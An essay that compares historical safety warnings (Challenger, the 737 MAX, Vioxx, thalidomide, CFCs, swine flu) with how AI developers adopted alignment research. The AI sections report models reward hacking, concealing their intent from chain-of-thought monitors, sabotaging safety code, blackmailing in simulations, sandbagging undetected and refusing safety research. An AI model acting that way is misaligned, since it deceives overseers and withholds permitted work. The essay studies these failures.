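The Commission criticised Marshall's managers for keeping serious problems to themselves and concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice to please a major customer. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, writes that she started from a similar view and picked the launch as an example of organisational misconduct. After years in an archive of more than 122,000 pages, she concluded that the launch was a mistake made by people following the rules.

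In 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage, and Mulloy waived it before six consecutive flights. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but a NASA waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, saw "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found that the phrase also appeared on charts for other shuttle parts, because a written procedure required engineers to decide whether each remaining risk was acceptable.

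From these records, Vaughan traced the normalisation of deviance. After a flight, engineers found damage that the design did not allow for and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, found what looked like a margin of safety, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next shuttle came back safely, that level of damage became the standard for judging the following flight. The engineers came to accept more and more erosion without deciding to accept the amount they ended up with. Near-miss bias may have contributed, but the process also relied on careful written assessments, many of them by the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch.

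Money influenced which problems got attention. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on eroded O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive to replace, while the erosion had no serious economic consequences.

Her second idea, *structural secrecy*, explains why nobody higher up intervened. An organisation's structure can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when no one is concealing anything. NASA's pre-launch reviews began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments. By the time the reviews reached the top level, engineers had cut them to two pages and ten minutes, leaving out the doubts and contradictory data.

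NASA reorganised after Challenger, then lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts in 2003. The cause was foam that came off the fuel tank, a problem engineers had also grown used to. Vaughan, who worked for the board that investigated Columbia, describes in *System Effects* how the reforms fell short. The commission that investigated Challenger had called for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. The office NASA created lacked that authority, and the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other improvements.

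Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the final night, when two engineers objected plainly and their managers understood them. But it implies that replacing the managers, as NASA did, would not stop their successors from making the same mistake.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

A fault in a single sensor could cause MCAS, a flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX, to push the aircraft's nose down. On 29 October 2018, 17 months after the MAX entered passenger service, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued a directive on 7 November warning pilots about the problem.

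On 3 December 2018, FAA analysts finished a risk assessment of a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX. They projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if the fault went uncorrected, FlightGlobal reported. The projected death toll was 2,920.9, according to Gizmodo Australia. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA then grounded the type.

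Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that investigated the Boeing 737 Max crashes, accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice". According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency replied that it had used the assessment to confirm its decision to warn pilots.

That reply is easier to understand given that, on the FAA's estimate, the chance of another crash in the 14 weeks between the assessment and the second crash was only about 1%, and Boeing was already working on a software fix. This rough figure assumes that each aircraft flies for 30 years, so 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service that winter, and they flew for about 100 aircraft-years in total during those 14 weeks.

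The FAA's estimate of further 737 MAX crashes was far too low. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a Boeing test pilot who took longer than that in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The first crash was also a reason to doubt the estimate, because it came within the small fleet's first 17 months.

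Democratic staff wrote that report in harsh language. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) highlights its finding that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The number may have contributed to the decision to keep flying because it was alarming over 30 years but reassuring over three months. Both readings depended on the same unproven assumption about pilots.

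### Four years of Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as a painkiller gentler on the stomach. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis compared it with naproxen, an older drug. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. Merck publicly favoured the second explanation. This was reasonable, but naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had written privately in March 2000 that the heart problems were clearly there and probably came from the way Vioxx worked.

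The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the results too. Its advisers discussed them in February 2001, and a warning about the heart findings appeared on the label in April 2002. Vioxx stayed on sale and brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003. In 2004, a trial testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon showed that patients taking it had about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes of those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide that September. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

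Merck acted quickly once it had a placebo comparison, but what it and the FDA assumed during the four years without one mattered more. Both treated an unresolved question as a reason to keep the drug on the market, and neither made sure that a trial designed to answer the question was done first.

### A drug reviewer's doubts

Frances Kelsey had just joined the FDA in September 1960 when the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a company to start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey considered the safety data too thin and sent the application back. Each time Merrell resubmitted it, she asked for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. The company complained to her superiors.

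Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide. She asked Merrell for more evidence, including evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where Merrell had given out samples under the loose rules for drug trials.

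Kelsey delayed thalidomide for months before anyone had reported birth defects, because Merrell had not shown that the drug was safe. She had not foreseen the defects, though people often say she had. The lack of proof of safety was enough to hold up the drug because Merrell carried the burden of proof. If Kelsey had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, she would have lost the argument in 1960, just as Boisjoly did in 1986.

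Congress strengthened the rule in 1962 by ending automatic approval and requiring companies to prove that drugs work. Some economists have since argued that the stricter system delays useful medicines. Patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to identify than those a drug has injured, so the harm from delay is easy to overlook.

### From an ozone paper to a treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light, though nobody had yet measured any loss. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom breaks down ozone and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

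Manufacturers disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because pump sprays and other propellants worked nearly as well. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported a steep fall in springtime ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFC production by half. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

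Governments therefore took four years to act on the part of the warning that was cheapest to address, and 13 to agree on the rest. Even then, they signed before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone loss and before substitutes were readily available. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

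### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. According to Hansen and Tickner, experts were so alarmed partly because new strains had typically appeared at a low level late in one flu season and returned in force the next. One theory also predicted a major epidemic every 11 years, which made one plausible in 1977, and another predicted that deadly strains would return after 60 or 70 years.

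David Sencer, director of the US Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population. President Gerald Ford called in leading scientists, who backed the plan unanimously, though some felt that he had made up his mind before they arrived. Ford asked Congress for $135 million and later said, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it." In a British study, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, but this did not stop the campaign.

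By December, about 40 million people had received the vaccine. Officials then suspended the campaign because of 107 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome affected one in 100,000–200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic did not occur. The government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

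The decision to spend $135 million on the vaccine seems reasonable given what experts believed in March 1976. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of a similar loss, the spending was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above 3.5%, or above 7% if it could have prevented only half. The odds looked at least that high at the time, and Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction.

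The better criticism is that officials treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. A member of the advisory committee suggested producing the doses and storing them until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Sencer and a few others reportedly discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They may have been right, but the full committee never properly debated stockpiling, which would have kept most of the protection without exposing anyone to side effects.

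### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) tells the histories of 14 hazards. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896 and the first credible warning about asbestos from 1898, decades before serious regulation of either. The agency suggests that such delays generally occur because the costs of prevention are usually visible, immediate and borne by identifiable people, whereas the harm from failing to act comes later and falls on people who are harder to identify.

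All 14 histories in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* concern warnings that people failed to act on in time, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The introduction to the second volume (2013) calls the original hazards "a selection". Because the editors chose cases by how they ended, the first volume can show how warnings fail but not how often. The second volume is somewhat broader, with five stories that, by PreventionWeb's count, illustrate the benefits of a quick response.

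It also contains Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms. They agreed that four were false alarms: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. The full list breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Science still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
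| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The table only partly supports Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Among the 32 cases they class as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If the unsettled cases all turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half. Their definition also excludes the MMR scare, because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell. Hansen and Tickner started from critics' complaints, so their 88 cases can't show what share of all precautionary rules is unnecessary.

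The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter in the same volume, criticises scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. That standard makes sense for a journal, where a false claim can mislead other researchers, but a regulator also has to consider the harm that waiting could cause.

### What separated the cases

| Case | Who had to prove what | Who could act alone | Cost of acting on the warning | Substitute |
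|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Engineers, that launching was unsafe | Thiokol, in practice | Probably a short delay | A warmer day |
| 737 MAX | FAA analysts, that the aircraft should stop flying | The FAA, for US airlines | Grounding a new fleet | Older aircraft, in limited numbers |
| Vioxx | Critics, that it caused heart attacks | Merck | About $2.5 billion a year in sales | Older painkillers |
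| Thalidomide | The company, that it was safe | Kelsey, 60 days at a time | One company's sales | Other sedatives |
| CFCs | Scientists, that ozone was at risk | Nobody | Replacing a widely used chemical | Easy for sprays, slow for the rest |
| Swine flu | Doubters, that waiting was safe | The President, once Congress had paid | $135 million, plus side effects | Storing the vaccine |

Six famous cases can't establish a general rule, but they do count against the idea that giving somebody the power to stop a dangerous activity is enough. Thiokol, the FAA and Merck all had that power. Hardy had said he would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, so its managers could have prevented the disaster by repeating the recommendation against launching that they had made two hours earlier.

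Warnings can also go unheeded when acting on them would cause little disruption. That afternoon, Thiokol's staff had talked about waiting until noon or later the same day. Mulloy was thinking about a permanent 53°F rule that could disrupt the schedule for months. The two sides were arguing about different decisions, and a one-day delay might have been easier to accept if somebody had separated it from the general rule.

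The burden of proof fits the pattern better. In all three failures, the people who wanted to stop had to make their case with incomplete data, while Kelsey could cite the gaps in the company's data. However, the 1976 campaign shows the risk of reversing the burden. Once officials accepted that a pandemic was plausible, the people who wanted to wait had to show that waiting was safe, and they couldn't.

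Substitutes seem to help most in getting warnings heeded when the company giving up a product can profit from the replacement. Patients could switch from Vioxx to naproxen, but Merck gained nothing from the switch. DuPont could hope to sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and AI

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the histories of tobacco, climate change and the early internet to argue for early action on AI, according to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. They favour policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure by developers, outside audits and the reporting of harmful incidents. They wrote the report for a working group advising the state's governor and revised a March draft after public comments (Governor of California, 2025).

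The tobacco and fossil-fuel cases support disclosure because companies knew more than they admitted. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, but cigarette makers publicly called the link unproven for decades, and one of them called doubt "our product" in a 1969 memo. Exxon's scientists accurately projected global warming from the late 1970s onwards, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public. Outsiders could have challenged those statements much earlier if they had seen the internal research.

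How well this applies to AI is debatable. Epidemiologists could count deaths among people who already smoked, whereas some of the most serious warnings about AI concern harms nobody has yet observed. The ozone case is closer to AI, since the first restrictions came before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. But Molina and Rowland could describe the chemistry precisely, and few predictions about AI rest on a mechanism that scientists understand so well. A government that acts early could also choose the wrong target, as the United States did in 1976.

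Concealment may also be a smaller part of the problem in AI than it was in tobacco, because AI developers publish many findings about the dangers of their own models and cigarette makers did not. Vioxx and Challenger may be closer parallels, because many of the people involved had seen the worrying data but disagreed about what it meant. In such cases, a rule about who has to prove what before a release would help more than disclosure.

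Restraint would also mean giving up more than it did with cigarettes, because AI, like fossil fuels, is useful for so many things. For most customers, the nearest substitute for one company's AI model is a competitor's model, which may carry the same risk. CFC producers were in a similar position. If one had stopped production alone in 1980, its customers could have bought from the others, and about as much chlorine would have reached the stratosphere.

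## Which alignment findings changed how models are trained and tested

Large AI developers describe parts of their training and testing in system cards and risk reports, so readers can trace some alignment findings from publication into practice. Developers choose what to disclose in these documents, but they have included some embarrassing admissions.

### Learning from human feedback

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the scoring program. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind instead showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict the answers and used its predictions as the score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons,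 which took a person less than an hour to make.

In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a set of models made by applying the method to its language model GPT-3, and made them the default for its customers. Testers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November. The idea took four and a half years to get from paper to product, but OpenAI adopted it almost immediately once researchers had shown that it made a language model more useful.

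Training models on human feedback is poor evidence that developers heed safety research, because adopting it required no sacrifice. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay posted in 2025, uses it as an example of work that is hard to classify. The method's inventors meant it as an alignment technique, but it made chatbots profitable and so helped pay for more capable models. It also introduced sycophancy, because people tend to rate flattering answers highly.

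### Reward hacking

Developers have a commercial reason to stop models cheating in training, because customers don't want a coding assistant that deletes failing tests. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that GPT-4o was very effective at catching reward hacking by a more capable model in a major training run when it could read that model's chain of thought.

That November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other settings. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and when the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. They reduced the wider misbehaviour with what they call *inoculation prompting*, which means telling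 the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, presumably because a model that cheats with permission is not learning to break rules in general.

By April 2026, Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model listed inoculation prompting as a backup. The main defences were checking tasks for loopholes before training, which turned up many problems, and running an automated monitor during training. Anthropic tested a key part of the monitor on realistic cheats, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the cheat as permitted.

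Adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no work, which helps explain why adoption took five months at most. Finding every loophole is much harder. Anthropic wrote that it had mitigated but not eliminated reward hacking, and OpenAI's 2026 incident also involved cheating.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

A developer can train a model to pass the test that revealed a fault without removing the fault in other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for training that improves behaviour beyond the test. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly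 on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

Anthropic seems to have applied the principle before it published the paper. Its April report describes a fix for models that resorted to blackmail in simulated settings. The fix took several months to develop and used training data very unlike the test. Measuring delays from publication would miss this, because a company's researchers can tell their colleagues first. According to the same report, Anthropic deliberately left whistleblowing by the model alone because it had not studied the cause well enough to fix it properly.

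In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing what often happens, which is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over in some experiments. But a company that has adopted the better method should not assume it has solved the problem.

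### Classifiers that block dangerous answers

A *classifier* is a separate program that checks users' requests and a model's answers, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. Early in 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way to train classifiers from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In automated tests, attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden answers (*jailbreaks*) succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing by about 24% and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

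In May 2025, about four months later, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with classifiers meant to prevent its use for biological weapons. Adoption was relatively easy because nobody had to retrain the model, and Anthropic's safety framework called for stronger safeguards at that level of ability. Anthropic has kept the practice, releasing Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

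The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Until that April, the bioweapon classifiers had never run on traffic from the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic had already adopted the research by then, so checking only for adoption would have missed the gap.

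### Looking inside models before release

*Interpretability* researchers study a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data. About six months later, Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

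In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the tools found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that it suspected it was being tested, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026). Reading the transcripts would have missed this, because the model had not written that suspicion down.

Claude models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged that its improved pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and released Fable 5.1.

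### The call to keep chains of thought readable

The OpenAI researchers who used GPT-4o to catch cheating also tried penalising a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to.

Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that it will edit a test instead of fixing the code, and then does so. If the program that scores the attempt (the *grader*) reads the chain of thought and gives a low score, training discourages both the edit and the sentence announcing it. The model may learn to drop the sentence more easily than it learns to stop making the edit. If the grader never sees the chain of thought, training doesn't reward the model for hiding its plans there.

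*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a joint position paper, gives two reasons why chains of thought can expose misbehaviour. First, a model sometimes has to write its reasoning down. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text, so it must put longer reasoning into words and read them back. Second, a model may write down its reasoning on easier tasks out of habit, which it could lose more easily than the need to write down longer reasoning.

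"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" lists several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. One is penalising what a model writes in that reasoning. More reinforcement learning could also make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Training the final answers to look good could affect the reasoning too, because the same parameters produce both. New designs might let models reason at length without writing anything.

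The paper has 41 authors, including OpenAI's Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's Shane Legg, and staff from Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. The authors did not speak for their employers. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed the paper. Nobody from xAI or a Chinese developer signed it.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers build tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought (its *monitorability*), publish the results in system cards, and weigh them in decisions about training and release. It does not recommend a ban on supervising chains of thought, because some forms of supervision might make models safer. Anthropic and OpenAI went further and made it a policy not to train against chains of thought.

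### How well developers kept to it

Five months after the call, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests to measure monitorability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has sections on monitorability and on how far the model can control what it writes.

Keeping graders away from the chain of thought proved harder. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had "continued our practice" of not training on the chain of thought. Anthropic had not followed that practice consistently. A comment in the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes an outside review of the earlier Opus 4. Anthropic had privately told the reviewers that training had put limited pressure on that model to hide misaligned reasoning.

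Two technical errors followed. One exposed the chain of thought to graders in under 0.01% of training samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of training. The other, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, gave the scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). It was confined to three areas, including office work and operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

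In August, Anthropic published new estimates, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary, quotes and describes as lower bounds.

| Claude model | Exposed episodes used in training |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, perhaps because it counts only episodes that Anthropic later used in training. But the leaks had continued in later models. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources after believing almost all of them were gone. It also concluded that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability. New controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%, according to a Benzinga story on Webull.

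*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that noticing the mistake in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on future training would have taken a couple of weeks. One suggestion was to read 100 random examples of what the graders see. If 8% of examples expose the chain of thought, the chance that all 100 would look clean is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. At Opus 4.8's rate of 0.27%, however, a reader would find nothing about three times out of four, so the smaller leaks need an automatic check.

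Redwood Research guessed that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping the chain of thought out of all of them. The recommendation was easy to follow and nobody had rejected it. If that guess is right, the failure to follow it looks much like organisational inertia. In Anthropic's defence, Redwood Research also noted that the company's safety case did not rely much on chains of thought, so protecting them had not been a top priority.

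The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect this kind of training automatically, run it on past training, and found that graders had read the chains of thought of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small, because showing the grader the chain of thought had made no easily measured difference to its scores, and monitorability had stayed fairly constant. OpenAI showed a draft to outsiders, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern.

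The remaining concern was rare events. If a model mentioned a dangerous aim in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 attempts in every million. This is too few to shift an average score, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn not to mention such aims. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at about 3%.

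The reviewer also warned campaigners and staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. Two other influences may each matter more: models learn from the outputs of earlier models, and pressure on final answers also affects reasoning. A developer could follow the rule perfectly and still have chains of thought that reveal little.

### When a model becomes harder to read

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to respond to evidence that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for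 its new Astra model* quotes the system card's phrase "a substantial decrease". Gizmodo reported that in one test, simply telling the model about a monitor could make it write disproportionately less.

OpenAI released Astra anyway. It pointed out that the worst results came from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than the previous model. It also extended automated monitoring for misalignment to all outside use of Astra with tools, which took significant computing power. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside other evidence, and OpenAI's account suggests that it did.

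Chains of thought still have some use. Anthropic argued in April that if Mythos Preview didn't mention a topic in its written reasoning, it probably wasn't reasoning about that topic at length, step by step. Part of its evidence came from a test that replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card, gives a success rate of about 86% with either version, so the model was not relying on a code hidden in the exact wording.

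A rule against training on models' written reasoning protects less as models get better at working without it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a more active approach, which rewards models for chains of thought that help a monitor predict what they will do. This improved monitorability across several settings, including in models where it had already declined. The researchers don't yet know how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

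### Counting papers and asking benchmark makers

These cases come mostly from two companies that are unusually open about their work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classifies 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety or reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use.

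The count measures what researchers published on, so it doesn't show what developers used. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where developers usually say what they have adopted, and their data end before most of the changes described above.

Researchers who make safety tests often can't tell whether anybody uses them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions for comparing models. One recalled, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". The participants who worked in industry said their employers relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five people recruited largely through professional networks and social media can't represent a field. They also worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, not loss of control. Still,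 they hadn't heard of a developer adopting their work, and they are the people most likely to hear of it.

### Fixes after government tests

Government institutes can influence developers more directly, because some developers let them test models before release. The clearest examples are security fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured its safeguards, instead of just patching the flaw, in response to a jailbreak that government testers found. thezvi got the impression from Anthropic's August 2026 report that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods.

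The link between research findings and changes in training and testing is less certain for alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, in simulated work at an AI company. The institute found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with some safety research.

By April 2026, Anthropic had traced excessive refusals of this kind to an imbalance between two sets of training data and corrected it. The imbalance had made the model react to the style of a request. The timing is consistent with the institute having prompted the fix, but neither organization says it did, and Anthropic could have noticed the refusals itself. The problem persists. The August report describes Claude declining part of a project to find new ways of making models misaligned, and staff discovered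 the refusal three days later. Thezvi doubts that Claude was wrong to decline.

Security faults are easier to fix because a tester can demonstrate an attack and, once an engineer has patched the fault, both can check that the attack no longer works. Disclosure of these faults is also selective. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when outside assessors use non-public information, developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

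### What unpublished work might hide

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that many people there were building safety systems and that most of the work was unpublished. If he is right, outsiders underestimate how much safety research developers adopt. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives some ordinary reasons for not publishing: writing a good paper takes time, much useful safety work is engineering that nobody would think worth a paper, and some results would help attackers.

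The essay's author also suspects some "safety hoarding". A company might keep a technique secret to gain an advantage over competitors, or it might discover one that works but costs too much, and stay quiet to avoid criticism for not using it. The author is confident that companies keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why, and thinks the innocent reasons probably explain most of it.

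Staff accounts conflict on how freely OpenAI publishes safety research. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company published most of its research relevant to extreme risks, while a former colleague, Steven Adler, recalled pushback against publishing work that drew attention to such risks. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish but weighed the effort against the benefit.

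Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports revealed that the company had been carefully checking its training tasks, a practice outsiders knew little about, and that classifiers had been off for 11 months. Anthropic also disclosed that it had set up filters to keep published transcripts of a misbehaving model out of its training data, but had misconfigured them, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. A paper on the filters would have counted as proof that Anthropic had adopted the safeguard, even though it wasn't working properly.

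### Findings and their fates

| Finding | Made public | What developers did | Delay | What made it easy or hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's comparisons can replace a scoring program | 2017 | Made it standard training for chatbots | About 4½ years | It improved the product |
| Reward hacking can spread to wider misalignment | November 2025 | Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting | Five months at most | Cheap prompt, but endless loopholes |
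| Training unlike the test can carry over | May 2026 | Anthropic used similar training against blackmail | None; use came first | Each fix can take months |
| Classifiers stop most jailbreaks | Early 2025 | Anthropic deployed them with Opus 4 | About four months | No retraining, but one setting disabled them for some users |
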